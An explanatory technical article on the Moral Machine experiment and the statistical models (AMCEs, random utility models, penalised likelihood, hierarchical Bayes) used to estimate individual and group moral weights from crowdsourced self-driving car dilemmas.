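# Learning moral weights from crowdsourced self-driving car dilemmas

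## What the Moral Machine asked and what it collected

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened it in June 2016, and within eighteen months visitors had made almost 40 million choices. Other researchers have since fitted statistical models to these choices to estimate how much weight a person, a country or everyone together gives to factors such as age, the number of lives and obedience to the traffic signal. Some have turned the models into automatic voting systems that could, in principle, pick an outcome on the public's behalf.

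### From the trolley to the car

The question comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that dates back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. Philosophers have since varied the details to find out which ones change people's judgments.

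Self-driving cars gave the puzzle a practical side. A human driver in a crash reacts fast and mostly without thinking, but the makers of a self-driving car can settle its response beforehand, as Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) note in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. Somebody therefore has to decide what that response should be.

The first attempt to ask the public was fairly small. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of US residents recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% in the second survey when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. Participants in the third survey were nevertheless more willing to buy a car that protects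 its passengers at all costs than one that would sacrifice them to save more people. They imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for the protective car and 19 for the other.

These surveys varied only a few things, chiefly the number of pedestrians and who was sitting in the car. The same three researchers then planned a much larger study, and two colleagues at MIT, Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza, built it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Moral Machine experiment* that a conventional sample would have been too small, because a dozen possible preferences combine into millions of different crashes and comparing countries requires enough answers from each. So they made the survey into a game and hoped that it would spread, which it did.

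### One dilemma, and how the site made the others

Awad and colleagues print an example in which two pictures appear side by side under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The car's brakes have suddenly failed. In the left picture, it stays on course and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. In the right picture, it swerves and kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the picture that seems preferable. A button opens a written description for anyone who cannot make out the icons. The visitor knows for certain who everybody is and who will die, and has no third option.

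Each such question is a *dilemma*, and each of its two possible outcomes is an *alternative*, which describes who lives and under what circumstances. Visitors answered the dilemmas in sessions of 13. At the end of a session, the site showed them which character they had spared most, which they had sacrificed most, and how their priorities compared with everyone else's. They could share this summary, leave, or play again.

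The dilemmas use twenty types of character: a man, a woman, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, male and female executives, athletes and doctors, a "large" man, a "large" woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each group in a dilemma has between one and five members.

Twelve of the 13 dilemmas in a session each isolate a single contrast, and the supplement to Awad and colleagues' article describes how each is generated. For an age dilemma, the program draws a number from one to five, then draws that many pairs of characters. Each pair matches a younger character with an older one of the same sex, such as a boy with a man or a woman with an elderly woman. The younger characters go on one side and the older ones on the other, so the two groups have the same size and the same mix of sexes. For a dilemma about numbers, the program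 puts identical groups on both sides and adds extra characters to one of them. Dilemmas about species, gender, fitness and social status have their own procedures, and each of the six contrasts appears twice in a session. The thirteenth dilemma is random, with any characters in any numbers on either side.

The program also varies three circumstances on top of the characters:

- which group dies if the car stays on course and which if it swerves;
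- whether one group is inside the car or both are pedestrians;
- whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, crossing illegally, or crossing where there is no signal at all.

The experiment has nine factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness, social status, intervention (stay or swerve), relation to the car, and legality. Legality does not apply to passengers, since they are not crossing the road, and the site never offers a choice between two groups of passengers. The six recipes yield 1,421,927 pairings of groups, and the circumstances give each pairing 18 versions, making about 26 million dilemmas. The random dilemma comes from a far larger pool.

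An age dilemma always has equal numbers on both sides, and a numbers dilemma always has the same characters on both sides, plus extra ones on one side. A choice between one child and several old people can therefore appear only in the random dilemma, so at most one dilemma in 13 is of this kind.

### What Awad and colleagues found

The 2018 study covers 39.61 million decisions made by visitors in 233 countries and territories between 23 June 2016 and 20 December 2017. About 2.3 million self-selected people took part, making an average of about 17 decisions each, or little more than one session's worth. The dataset therefore contains little information about any one person, despite its enormous size.

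To summarise them, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between profiles that differ in several attributes at once. Its main product is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE): the average change in the probability that respondents spare a group when one feature of the group changes and the others vary at random. For age,

AMCE(age) = average over *r* of { P(spare | young, *r*) − P(spare | old, *r*) },

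where *r* stands for everything else about the dilemma, such as the signal or whether the car must swerve. The result was 0.49. Since a visitor has to spare one group or the other, a gap of 0.49 means that the younger group survived in roughly three cases out of four (about 0.745 against 0.255). An AMCE of 0 would mean that age made no difference on average, and an AMCE of 1 that the young always won.

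Paulo and colleagues give all nine effects as numbers:

| Respondents tended to spare | AMCE |
|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.58 |
| more characters over fewer | 0.51 |
| the young over the old | 0.49 |
| legal over illegal crossers | 0.35 |
| higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| the fit over the large | 0.16 |
| women over men | 0.12 |
| pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

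The top three preferences are much stronger than the rest, and the study presents them as possible building blocks for rules about machines. Whether the car had to swerve was among the factors that mattered least to visitors. That is a little surprising, because much of the philosophical literature on trolley problems is about the difference between acting and letting things happen.

About half a million visitors also filled in a survey about themselves. When Awad and colleagues split them by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion, no split reversed the direction of any of the nine effects. For example, both men and women spared female characters more often than male ones, though women showed a stronger preference.

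Countries differed more. The researchers computed the nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, put them on a common scale and ran an algorithm that grouped similar countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

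The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. The preference for people crossing legally was about equally strong in all three clusters. Because the common scale measures each country against the others, it can make a modest difference in actual choices look large. But the clusters are consistent with evidence from outside the game. The further a country is from the United States culturally, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its moral preferences on the site differ from American ones (a rank correlation of 0.49).

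### A choice as evidence of a weighted sum

An AMCE describes what a crowd did. The modelling work instead assumes that people choose between two alternatives as if they gave each consideration a weight, added up the weights on each side, and took the side with the higher total. The assumption is only that visitors' choices fit this pattern on the whole, whether or not they did any sums in their heads.

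To use the idea, a researcher first has to describe each alternative as a list of numbers, called its *feature vector*. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses 23 features: a count for each of the 20 character types, the total number of characters, their relation to the car and the legality of the crossing. In the example above, swerving spares the pedestrians, so its vector has a 2 for elderly men, a 1 for elderly women, zeros for the other characters, and entries that mark those spared as pedestrians crossing illegally. Staying on course spares the passengers, so its vector has a 1 each for man, woman and boy.

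*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) instead translates the characters into 18 abstract features such as "old", "female" and "doctor", so a female doctor counts as both "female" and "doctor". The choice of encoding limits what a model can learn, because the model cannot give weight to a distinction that no feature marks.

A *moral weight* is the number that a fitted model gives to a feature, and it says how strongly that feature pushes a choice. The name promises more than the number delivers: a moral weight describes choices, and is no finding about what is right. The *utility* of an alternative *x* is its score, the sum of its features times their weights:

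u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) fitted several models to the Moral Machine data, and its supplementary tables include weights that can serve as an illustration. A boy has a weight of 1.130, a woman 0.865, a man 0.692, an elderly woman 0.365 and an elderly man 0.263. If only the characters count, sparing the three passengers is worth 0.692 + 0.865 + 1.130 = 2.687, and sparing the three pedestrians is worth 2 × 0.263 + 0.365 = 0.891. The passengers' total is much higher, so the car should stay on course according to these weights.

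Real people would not all agree, and the same person might answer differently on another day. A *random utility model* allows for this. It assumes that a person picks the alternative with the higher utility after random noise has been added to each, so that the model predicts probabilities:

P(choose *a* over *b*) = F(u(a) − u(b)).

Here F rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two utilities are equal. Its exact shape depends on the noise. Normally distributed noise gives the *Thurstone-Mosteller model*, which Noothigattu and colleagues use. Kim and colleagues use the *logistic choice model*, in which F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With the logistic curve, the utility gap of 1.796 in the example gives a probability of about 0.86 that a respondent lets the car stay on course.

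The prediction depends only on the gap between two utilities, which makes the utilities easy to misread. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9. On the logistic curve, that probability corresponds to a utility gap of about 2.2, whatever the two utilities are. It does not mean that society values the young patient nine times as much. Comparing weights across models also requires care, since a gap of 1 means a probability of 0.73 with logistic noise and 0.84 in the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

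Awad and colleagues note that a visitor could follow a rule as simple as always letting the car stay on course. A weighted sum can represent this visitor by giving staying on course a very large weight and every other feature a weight near zero. For a visitor who cares about age only when both groups are crossing legally, the weight on age depends on another feature, and a weighted sum can't represent that unless the researcher adds a feature for the combination.

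### Why an AMCE is not a weight

An AMCE behaves quite differently from a moral weight, although both attach a number to something like age.

An AMCE is an average over a population and a particular set of dilemmas, so it changes when the dilemmas change. In the age dilemmas of the 2018 study, a younger group always faced an older one. Suppose that half of these dilemmas had set young against young or old against old. In that half, each group would survive half the time, whatever people think about age. The overall survival rate of the young would then drop from 0.745 to about 0.62, that of the old would rise from 0.255 to about 0.38, and the AMCE would shrink from 0.49 to about 0.245, even though people's views were the same. The site did later add a small number of such dilemmas, and Awad and colleagues left them out of the main results for this reason. They expected that including them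 on the same terms as the others would halve five of the nine effects. If the model is right, adding such dilemmas should not change a moral weight, because two groups of the same age have no age difference for the weight to apply to.

The second difference is that a fitted model puts every feature on one scale, so its weights can be added up and compared. Suppose the car must spare either one girl or a group of elderly men. The AMCEs for age and for number are almost the same size, but they come from separate sets of dilemmas, so adding or subtracting them doesn't give an answer. With the weights above, a girl counts for 1.291, four elderly men for 1.052 and five for 1.315. The model therefore favours the girl over four elderly men and scores the two sides almost equally when there are five.

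That precision requires more assumptions. The AMCE mainly assumes that the site really did randomise the dilemmas, and that neither their order nor the position of the pictures affected the answers. Unlike the AMCE, the prediction about the girl depends on a theory of how people decide, in particular on the assumption that a fifth elderly man adds exactly as much as the first. Very few of the choices used to learn the weights would have tested that assumption directly, since such trade-offs come up only in the random dilemmas.

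*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) is an extreme example of using fitted weights to predict verdicts on dilemmas nobody has judged. It fits a vector of 24 weights to the choices of each of 137 countries and, in one of its set-ups, applies the vectors to 10,000 new dilemmas. A computer generates these by drawing every feature at random between −1 and 1, which produces values that are impossible in a real scene, such as −0.5 doctors. The formula gives a verdict for every country, even though no visitor could judge such a dilemma.

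## Estimating one person's moral weights from a few choices

Estimating a visitor's moral weights requires turning the pictures into numbers. The Moral Machine data store each dilemma as two rows, one for each outcome. The documentation of *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), which keeps the original column names, gives an example. One row contains four passengers: a baby in a stroller, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat. The other has the same four types of character plus a male athlete, all pedestrians crossing legally. Each row lists 20 character counts between 0 and 5, their total, and codes for whether the group is inside the car, whether it dies if the car stays on course or if it swerves, and whether it crosses with no signal (0), legally (1) or illegally (2). Another column marks the group that the visitor saved, which in this example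 is the four passengers.

Some of the columns are easy to misread. "Man" counts only men with no further description, so it excludes male doctors. Each picture on the site shows the people who will die, so the "saved" column records the group the visitor did not click. Confusing the two would reverse the sign of every weight. When the feature vector describes the survivors, a positive weight means the feature makes a group more likely to be spared.

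### Counting characters or describing them

The 23 features used by Noothigattu and colleagues closely follow these columns. Each character type has its own weight, so a female doctor can count for more or less than separate weights for sex and profession would imply. But a choice about a female doctor gives no direct information about the weight of a male doctor.

The 23 features also include the total number of characters, which is redundant because it always equals the sum of the 20 counts. Adding 1 to the weight of the total and subtracting 1 from the weight of every character type leaves each alternative's utility unchanged. Infinitely many weight vectors therefore make identical predictions, and a weight of, say, 0.7 for a man means little until some rule determines how to divide the weight between the total and the character types. One common rule is to take the vector with the smallest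 sum of squared weights. If every character is worth 1 altogether, this rule gives the total a weight of 20/21 (about 0.95) and each character type 1/21 (about 0.05). Someone who looked only at the weight for "man" could wrongly conclude that a man's life counts for almost nothing.

The predictions are safe as long as the total equals the sum of the counts. This may not hold in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, which draws each feature of its artificial dilemmas independently. It uses 24 features, and *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 for the same data, including the total. If the two sets are the same, the total in an artificial dilemma no longer matches the counts, and the verdict depends partly on an arbitrary split of weight between them.

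Legality is awkward too, because Noothigattu and colleagues treat its three levels as a single feature. The data codes these levels as 0, 1 and 2, and a single weight on those codes would place legal crossing exactly halfway between crossing with no signal and crossing illegally. Crossing with no signal would more naturally go in the middle. Noothigattu and colleagues do not give the codes they used, so it is unclear whether their weights have this problem.

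They also leave out whether the car stays on course or swerves, so the answers of a visitor who always keeps it on course look like noise. Swerving had little influence on the average visitor, so the omission probably matters little overall, but it could badly distort the estimated weights of the few people who care about swerving. Baharav and colleagues do include this factor.

Kim and colleagues begin with 24 numbers for each alternative, covering the characters and circumstances such as a red light. They then multiply this list by a matrix with 18 rows and 24 columns, in which every entry is 0 or 1. Each row stands for an abstract feature, and a 1 marks the characters that have it. If Θ is the original list, A the matrix and w the 18 weights, the utility is

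u(Θ) = w·(AΘ).

For two elderly men and an elderly woman, the original list has a 2 and a 1 in separate entries, while the new list has a 3 for "old". A choice about any elderly character therefore helps to estimate the same weight.

This requires less data, but the model can't represent some opinions. A male doctor and a woman together have the same abstract features as a female doctor and a man, so the model must give the two pairs the same utility, even if the visitor values them differently. Using the 20 separate counts would allow the utilities to differ.

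Kim and colleagues also count illegal crossing once per person, so three people crossing against the light get a value of 3. If the feature has a negative weight, it lowers the group's utility five times as much for five offenders as for one. A single feature for the whole group would subtract the same amount however many people were crossing. Neither choice is obviously right, because it depends on whether people attribute the offence to each pedestrian or to the scene as a whole.

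There is some evidence that the abstract features improve predictions. Kim and colleagues fitted a single shared set of weights for each encoding, using eight choices from each respondent, and tested the predictions on the other five. The abstract version predicted better, which they attribute to its fewer, more general features.

### The likelihood of one person's answers

Suppose a visitor has answered *n* dilemmas. In dilemma *j*, she chose the alternative with feature vector xⱼ and rejected the one with feature vector zⱼ. Noothigattu and colleagues write her weight vector as β, so the utility of an alternative with feature vector x is the weighted sum β·x.

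The Thurstone-Mosteller model adds to each utility an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance ½. The difference between the two noisy utilities is then also normal, with mean β·(xⱼ − zⱼ) and variance ½ + ½ = 1. She chooses xⱼ when this difference is positive, which happens with probability

P(xⱼ chosen) = Φ(β·(xⱼ − zⱼ)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The variance of ½ is only a convention. Weights have no natural unit, and doubling both the weights and the standard deviation of the noise would not change any probability.

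If her answers are independent once her weights are given, the probability of the whole set is the product of these terms. Its logarithm is the log-likelihood:

L(β) = Σⱼ log Φ(β·(xⱼ − zⱼ)).

*Maximum likelihood estimation* picks the β that makes her answers most probable. Only the difference vectors xⱼ − zⱼ matter, so anything the two groups have in common drops out. For example, when each group has three people, the number of people contributes nothing.

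The function L is concave, which means that it has no minor peaks: a point from which no small step leads upwards is already a highest point. To see why, consider a single term, log Φ(t). Its slope is r(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ is the normal density. The slope of r itself is −r(t)·(t + r(t)), so the term is concave if t + r(t) is always positive. That is obvious when t is zero or more. When t = −s for some positive s, Φ(−s) equals the area under the density beyond s. Everywhere in that region u/s is greater than 1, so

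Φ(−s) < ∫ₛ^∞ (u/s) φ(u) du = φ(s)/s.

It follows that r(−s) > s, so t + r(t) is positive here as well. log Φ stays concave when its argument is a linear function of β, and a sum of such terms is also concave. A simple hill-climbing program therefore cannot get stuck below the maximum, which makes it practical to fit more than a million visitors.

The logistic choice model replaces Φ with the logistic curve:

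L(β) = −Σⱼ log(1 + e^(−β·(xⱼ − zⱼ))).

This function is concave too. Baharav and colleagues fit this version, although they describe their model as Thurstone-Mosteller.

The two versions differ mainly in how strongly surprising answers affect the estimate. Each answer pulls β along its difference vector with a strength equal to the slope of its term. In the logistic version, that strength never exceeds 1. With the normal noise of the Thurstone-Mosteller model, it keeps growing as answers become less expected, from 0.8 when the model predicts a tie to 3.3 when the model scored the chosen side 3 below the other. A careless click can therefore distort the estimate more in the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

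Suppose a visitor's weights are currently estimated at 0.5 for each adult, 0.9 for each child and −0.4 for a group crossing illegally. She must choose between two adults crossing illegally and one child crossing legally. Sparing the adults has a utility of 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, and sparing the child has a utility of 0.9. With this gap of 0.3, the probability that she spares the child is 0.57 with logistic noise and 0.62 with normal noise, so the prediction is very uncertain. If the offence counted once per person, as in Kim and colleagues' encoding, sparing the adults would have a utility of only 0.2, and the logistic probability that she spares the child would rise to 0.67.

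Suppose that she spares the adults. The difference vector, chosen minus rejected, is +2 for adults, −1 for children and +1 for illegal crossing. A step of hill climbing adds a small multiple of this vector to the weights. With a multiple of 0.1, the weights become 0.7, 0.8 and −0.3, so the adults now score 1.1 and the child 0.8. She may value adults more than the previous weights implied, value children less, or not mind the red light very much. It takes other answers to tell these explanations apart.

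### More weights than answers

Few other answers are available from each person. Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 per visitor, and used them to estimate 23 weights for each visitor. Fourteen answers to a given set of dilemmas can form at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns, which is little information for locating a person in a space with 23 dimensions.

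One would expect the estimates to be imprecise. In fact the problem is worse, because a best estimate often does not exist. Write dⱼ for the difference vector xⱼ − zⱼ, and suppose that a visitor's 14 difference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then the equations

β·d₁ = 1, β·d₂ = 1, …, β·d₁₄ = 1

have a solution, because 14 independent equations in 23 unknowns always do. Call the solution β*. It puts the chosen alternative ahead in every dilemma, so it fits all 14 choices perfectly. The same would be true if she had tossed a coin each time, since reversing an answer only reverses the sign of one difference vector and leaves the vectors independent.

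Multiplying β* by a larger number improves the fit further. With β*, each choice has a probability of 0.84 in the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and all 14 choices have a joint probability of about 0.09. The joint probability rises to 0.72 with 2β* and 0.98 with 3β*. It approaches 1 as the multiplier grows but never reaches it, so no finite weight vector gives the best fit.

The likelihood can lack a maximum at any finite weight even when a visitor's choices contradict each other. Suppose that a criminal appears in only one of her dilemmas, in the group she sacrificed. Lowering the weight of "criminal" makes that choice more probable without changing the probability of her other choices, so the likelihood keeps rising as the weight goes to minus infinity. If a character never appears in her dilemmas, any weight for it fits equally well. With twenty character types and only one session of dilemmas,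 it is hard to avoid having some characters that appear rarely or never.

In general, a finite estimate exists only if, for every direction of β, at least one answer agrees with it and at least one goes against it (Candès and Sur, 2018, *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*). This condition applies to both logistic and probit models.

They also recall a result by Thomas Cover on answers that are unrelated to the features, as if people tossed coins. In a large problem, a perfect fit is almost certain once the number of features exceeds half the number of answers. The Moral Machine encoding has 22 features apart from the redundant total, so by this rule a visitor would need to give more than 44 answers to avoid a perfect fit. Candès and Sur prove that even more are needed when the answers depend on the features, because a consistent person produces fewer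 contradictions. Their theorem assumes normally distributed features, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends it to a somewhat wider family of features and a wide range of two-way choice models. Counts of people and pets do not fit these assumptions very well, so 44 is only a rough guide, but the average visitor gives far fewer answers than that.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for large weights and maximise

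L(β) − (λ/2)·(β₁² + β₂² + … + β_d²),

where the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows faster than the fit can improve, so there is always a finite maximum, and it is unique even when features overlap. In Bayesian terms, the penalty amounts to assuming in advance that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Kim and colleagues use a normal prior of this kind for a comparison model that estimates each respondent's weights separately from eight choices.

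With so little data, though, λ determines much of the result. Suppose a visitor faces 14 dilemmas in which the only difference is one extra person, and she saves the larger group every time. The logistic model gives an extra person a weight of 1.87 with λ = 1 and 3.63 with λ = 0.1. The predicted probability that she saves the larger group is 87% with the smaller weight and 97% with the larger one. Her answers are the same in both cases, so the sign of such a weight is more trustworthy than its size.

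Noothigattu and colleagues report fitting all 1.3 million visitors by maximum likelihood, but they do not mention a penalty, a prior or a rule for stopping the hill climbing. Their software may have applied a penalty by default or stopped after a certain number of steps. In either case, an unreported technical choice would have set the size of many visitors' weights. This matters because the next stage of their system averages the weight vectors, so a visitor whose weights are ten times as large has ten times the influence on the average. They concede that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models and suggest pooling information across visitors to ease the problem.

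### A test on simulated voters

To check the fitting step, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters. They drew ten true weights for each voter at random around a shared average. The voters compared random pairs of alternatives, with noise following the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and the researchers estimated each voter's weights from the answers.

They then held elections among five alternatives, once with the true weights and once with the estimated ones. The voting rule was the Borda count, which awards an alternative more points the higher each voter ranks it. With 30 comparisons per voter, the two elections had the same winner in 84.3% of cases, and with 100 comparisons in 92.4%. Picking a winner at random would match 20% of the time. They also varied the set-up one element at a time:

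| Set-up | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 20 voters, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 alternatives instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These percentages measure the accuracy of the electorate as a whole, not of individual models. Doubling the number of voters raised the score from 84.3% to 89.3%, even though no voter answered more questions. Some of the accuracy must therefore come from individual errors cancelling out in the vote.

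The simulated voters were also easier to model than real people. They were built to choose by a weighted sum of the features, which visitors to the site may not do. Their weights are large compared with the noise, so a typical voter goes against her own weights in only about 6% of comparisons. Every comparison also varies all the features at once, while most dilemmas on the site isolate a single contrast.

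In the simulation closest to the Moral Machine, which had 20 features, the score after 30 comparisons was 74.6%. The Moral Machine has 23 features, and the average visitor gave fewer than 15 answers. A simulation with those numbers would probably have scored lower.

Noothigattu and colleagues could not repeat this test on the real visitors because nobody knows their true weights. They could have set aside a few of each visitor's answers and tried to predict them, as Kim and colleagues did, but they used the real data to evaluate only the later step of combining the visitors' weights.

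### People who answered more questions

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit, Kahng and colleagues, 2019) shows how the same model performs with more answers and fewer features. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that delivers surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipients compared pairs of organisations that might receive a donation. The organisations differed in seven features, including the local poverty rate and the travel time, and some participants also considered the type of food. Everyone answered 40 to 50 questions in the first session, and 13 people later answered another 50 to 100.

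The researchers then asked each person for 50 new comparisons to test how well the fitted models predicted their choices. For the 14 people with complete results, accuracy on these held-out comparisons ranged from 56% to 94%, with a median of 88% and a mean of about 83%. Noothigattu and colleagues, citing an earlier manuscript of this project, report roughly 90%. Accuracy did reach 90% for half of the 14, but for a few people the model was not much better than guessing, even with several times as many answers as a typical Moral Machine visitor gave.

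Participants had also written their own scoring rules, and 15 of them chose between their rule and the fitted model without knowing which was which. Ten chose the fitted model. Of the five who preferred their own rule, four thought it weighed the factors better because the fitted models had picked up patterns they disagreed with. The fifth preferred his rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, to a model that predicted 90%, because he did not trust his own case-by-case answers. People may therefore not accept a model's weights as their own even when it predicts their answers accurately.

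Lee and colleagues also tested whether a more flexible model would predict choices better. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, which a weighted sum of the original features cannot represent. Adding squared features captured this pattern but slightly lowered overall accuracy, which kept falling as higher powers were added, up to the fourth. Every extra feature adds a weight to estimate, and with so few answers the added error can outweigh the benefit of a more realistic model. In the same tests, normal noise gave better predictions overall than logistic noise.

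Few Moral Machine visitors have answered as many questions as these participants, so *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) keeps only people who gave between 100 and 500 responses. This makes individual estimates much more feasible, but it excludes the great majority of visitors, and people who play at least eight sessions of the game may not be typical. Baharav and colleagues instead pool the answers within each of the 137 countries with at least 1,000 responses and fit one weight vector per country, with a stated penalty (λ = 1, after putting the features on a common scale).

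Whether the shortage of answers per person matters depends on what the weights are for. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per voter is enough to find a population's average weight vector, given enough voters and freedom to choose the questions. Two per voter are enough to find how the weights vary across the population. Neither result provides an accurate model of any particular person. To get one from a single session, a researcher has to also use other people's answers, as a hierarchical Bayesian model does.

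## Estimating many people's weights together with a hierarchical Bayesian model

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates each person's moral weights and the spread of weights in their group at the same time, so each person's answers also help to estimate everybody else's weights. Kim and colleagues fitted such a model to the Moral Machine data, adapting it from a theory of how children learn values. A child sees only a few people make a few moral decisions, but learns principles that apply to strangers and new situations. A researcher with one session of dilemmas from each visitor has much the same problem.

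### A theory of how children learn values

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, begin with how people weigh their own welfare against that of others. Write Rᵢ for the welfare that person *i* gets from an outcome. A purely selfish person has the utility U⁰ᵢ = Rᵢ. Someone who also cares about others has the utility

U¹ᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)·U⁰ᵢ + γᵢ·Σⱼ αᵢⱼ·U⁰ⱼ,

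where the sum runs over everyone else. The number γᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much she cares about others in general, and αᵢⱼ sets how much she cares about person *j* in particular.

A society of 20 people has 380 values of αᵢⱼ, far too many to learn one at a time. The theory therefore derives them from a few abstract principles:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wᵢₚ·fₚ(i, j).

Here fₚ(i, j) is 1 if *i* and *j* have relationship *p* and 0 otherwise, and wᵢₚ is the weight that *i* gives to that relationship. The relationships include being kin, belonging to the same group, having helped each other, and both being people. The term φᵢⱼ covers personal attachments that no principle explains. A child who has noticed that a neighbour puts her family first can predict how the neighbour will treat a cousin who has just arrived in town.

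The learner infers people's weights from their decisions. She assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher utility, and that each person's weights come from a normal distribution centered on their group's average. She doesn't know the group averages in advance, so she estimates them along with the individual weights. She uses ordinary Bayesian inference, which makes weights more plausible if they explain the observed decisions and are common in the group.

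Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried this on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner mostly saw decisions by her own family and group. She soon estimated their weights well, but remained very unsure about the other group's weights, even after 2,000 observations.

The theory also covers how the learner's own values change, which can happen in two ways. In *external alignment*, she moves her weights towards those of people she cares about, by minimising

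Σᵢ αᵢ·Σₚ (wₚ − wᵢₚ)²,

where αᵢ is how much she values person *i*. A child who is attached to one parent starts by adopting that parent's weights. If the parent cares about the whole group, the child begins to value its other members too, and then to take on some of their values. This process mixes existing values but can't produce new ones.

In *internal alignment*, the learner adjusts her principles to fit her feelings about particular people. In one of the paper's examples, Huckleberry Finn grows attached to Jim, who has escaped from slavery, although Huck's principles give Jim little weight. Huck can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to people outside his own group, which also raises the value he places on others like Jim. Hatred of one person can narrow someone's principles in the same way. The evidence for both mechanisms comes from simulations, so it shows that they could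 work but not whether children learn this way.

### What the Moral Machine model keeps

Kim and colleagues keep the theory's ideas that choices depend on a weighted sum of abstract features and that people's weights cluster around their group's average. They drop external and internal alignment, so their model describes people's weights at one point in time but not how those weights arose or might change.

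The features also differ. Kinship and reciprocity are relationships between the person deciding and the people affected, whereas a Moral Machine visitor is a bystander to a crash among strangers. The 18 abstract features therefore describe the characters, such as "old" or "doctor". In the 2017 theory the weights are positive and sum to one, but a Moral Machine weight can be negative, which is necessary for features such as crossing illegally.

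The model has three layers. At the bottom are the choices, which follow the logistic choice model, with the utilities calculated from visitor *i*'s own weight vector wᵢ. In the middle are these weight vectors, which come from a normal distribution:

wᵢ ~ Normal(m, Σ).

The vector m is the *group norm*, the average weights of the group. The covariance matrix Σ describes how individuals' weights vary around this average. Its diagonal contains the variance of each weight, which is large for features people disagree about. The other entries describe how pairs of weights vary together. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had set these entries to zero for simplicity.

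At the top are the priors for m and Σ, which describe what the researchers assume before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the layers:

P(all w, m, Σ | choices) ∝ Πᵢ [P(choices of i | wᵢ)·P(wᵢ | m, Σ)]·P(m)·P(Σ).

The first factor favours weights that explain a visitor's answers, and the second favours weights that are common in her group. The second factor works like the penalty on large weights in a model of one person, except that it pulls the weights towards the group norm instead of zero, and the data help to determine how strongly it pulls.

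### One step of pooling by hand

Suppose that a group's weights for some feature have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25. One visitor's own answers suggest a weight of 3.0, but she has answered so few questions that this estimate has a variance of 1.0. If both sources of information are normally distributed, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance. The group has a precision of 1/0.25 = 4 and her own estimate has a precision of 1, so the pooled estimate is

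(4 × 1.0 + 1 × 3.0)/(4 + 1) = 1.4.

The combined estimate has a variance of 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2, lower than either of the variances that went into it. The visitor's answers move her estimate only a fifth of the way from the group norm to 3.0.

With four times as much information from her, the variance of her own estimate would fall to 0.25 and the pooled estimate would rise to 2.0. The pooled estimate would also move closer to 3.0 if the group were more divided, because the average of a divided group is weak evidence about any one member. With a group variance of 4 and her original answers, it would be 2.6.

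The off-diagonal entries of Σ extend this to features that a visitor's answers give no direct information about. Suppose that the weights for infancy and pregnancy each have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25 in the group, with a correlation of 0.8. If a visitor's answers raise her estimated weight for infancy from 1.0 to 1.4, her estimated weight for pregnancy rises by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, to 1.32, even if no pregnant woman appeared in her dilemmas. If the correlation were zero, it would stay at 1.0.

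The covariance matrix concerns people within one group, but Kim and colleagues explain it by describing a culture that values both of the same two features, infancy and pregnancy. Cultures that value infancy could also tend to value pregnancy even if the same isn't true of individuals within each culture.

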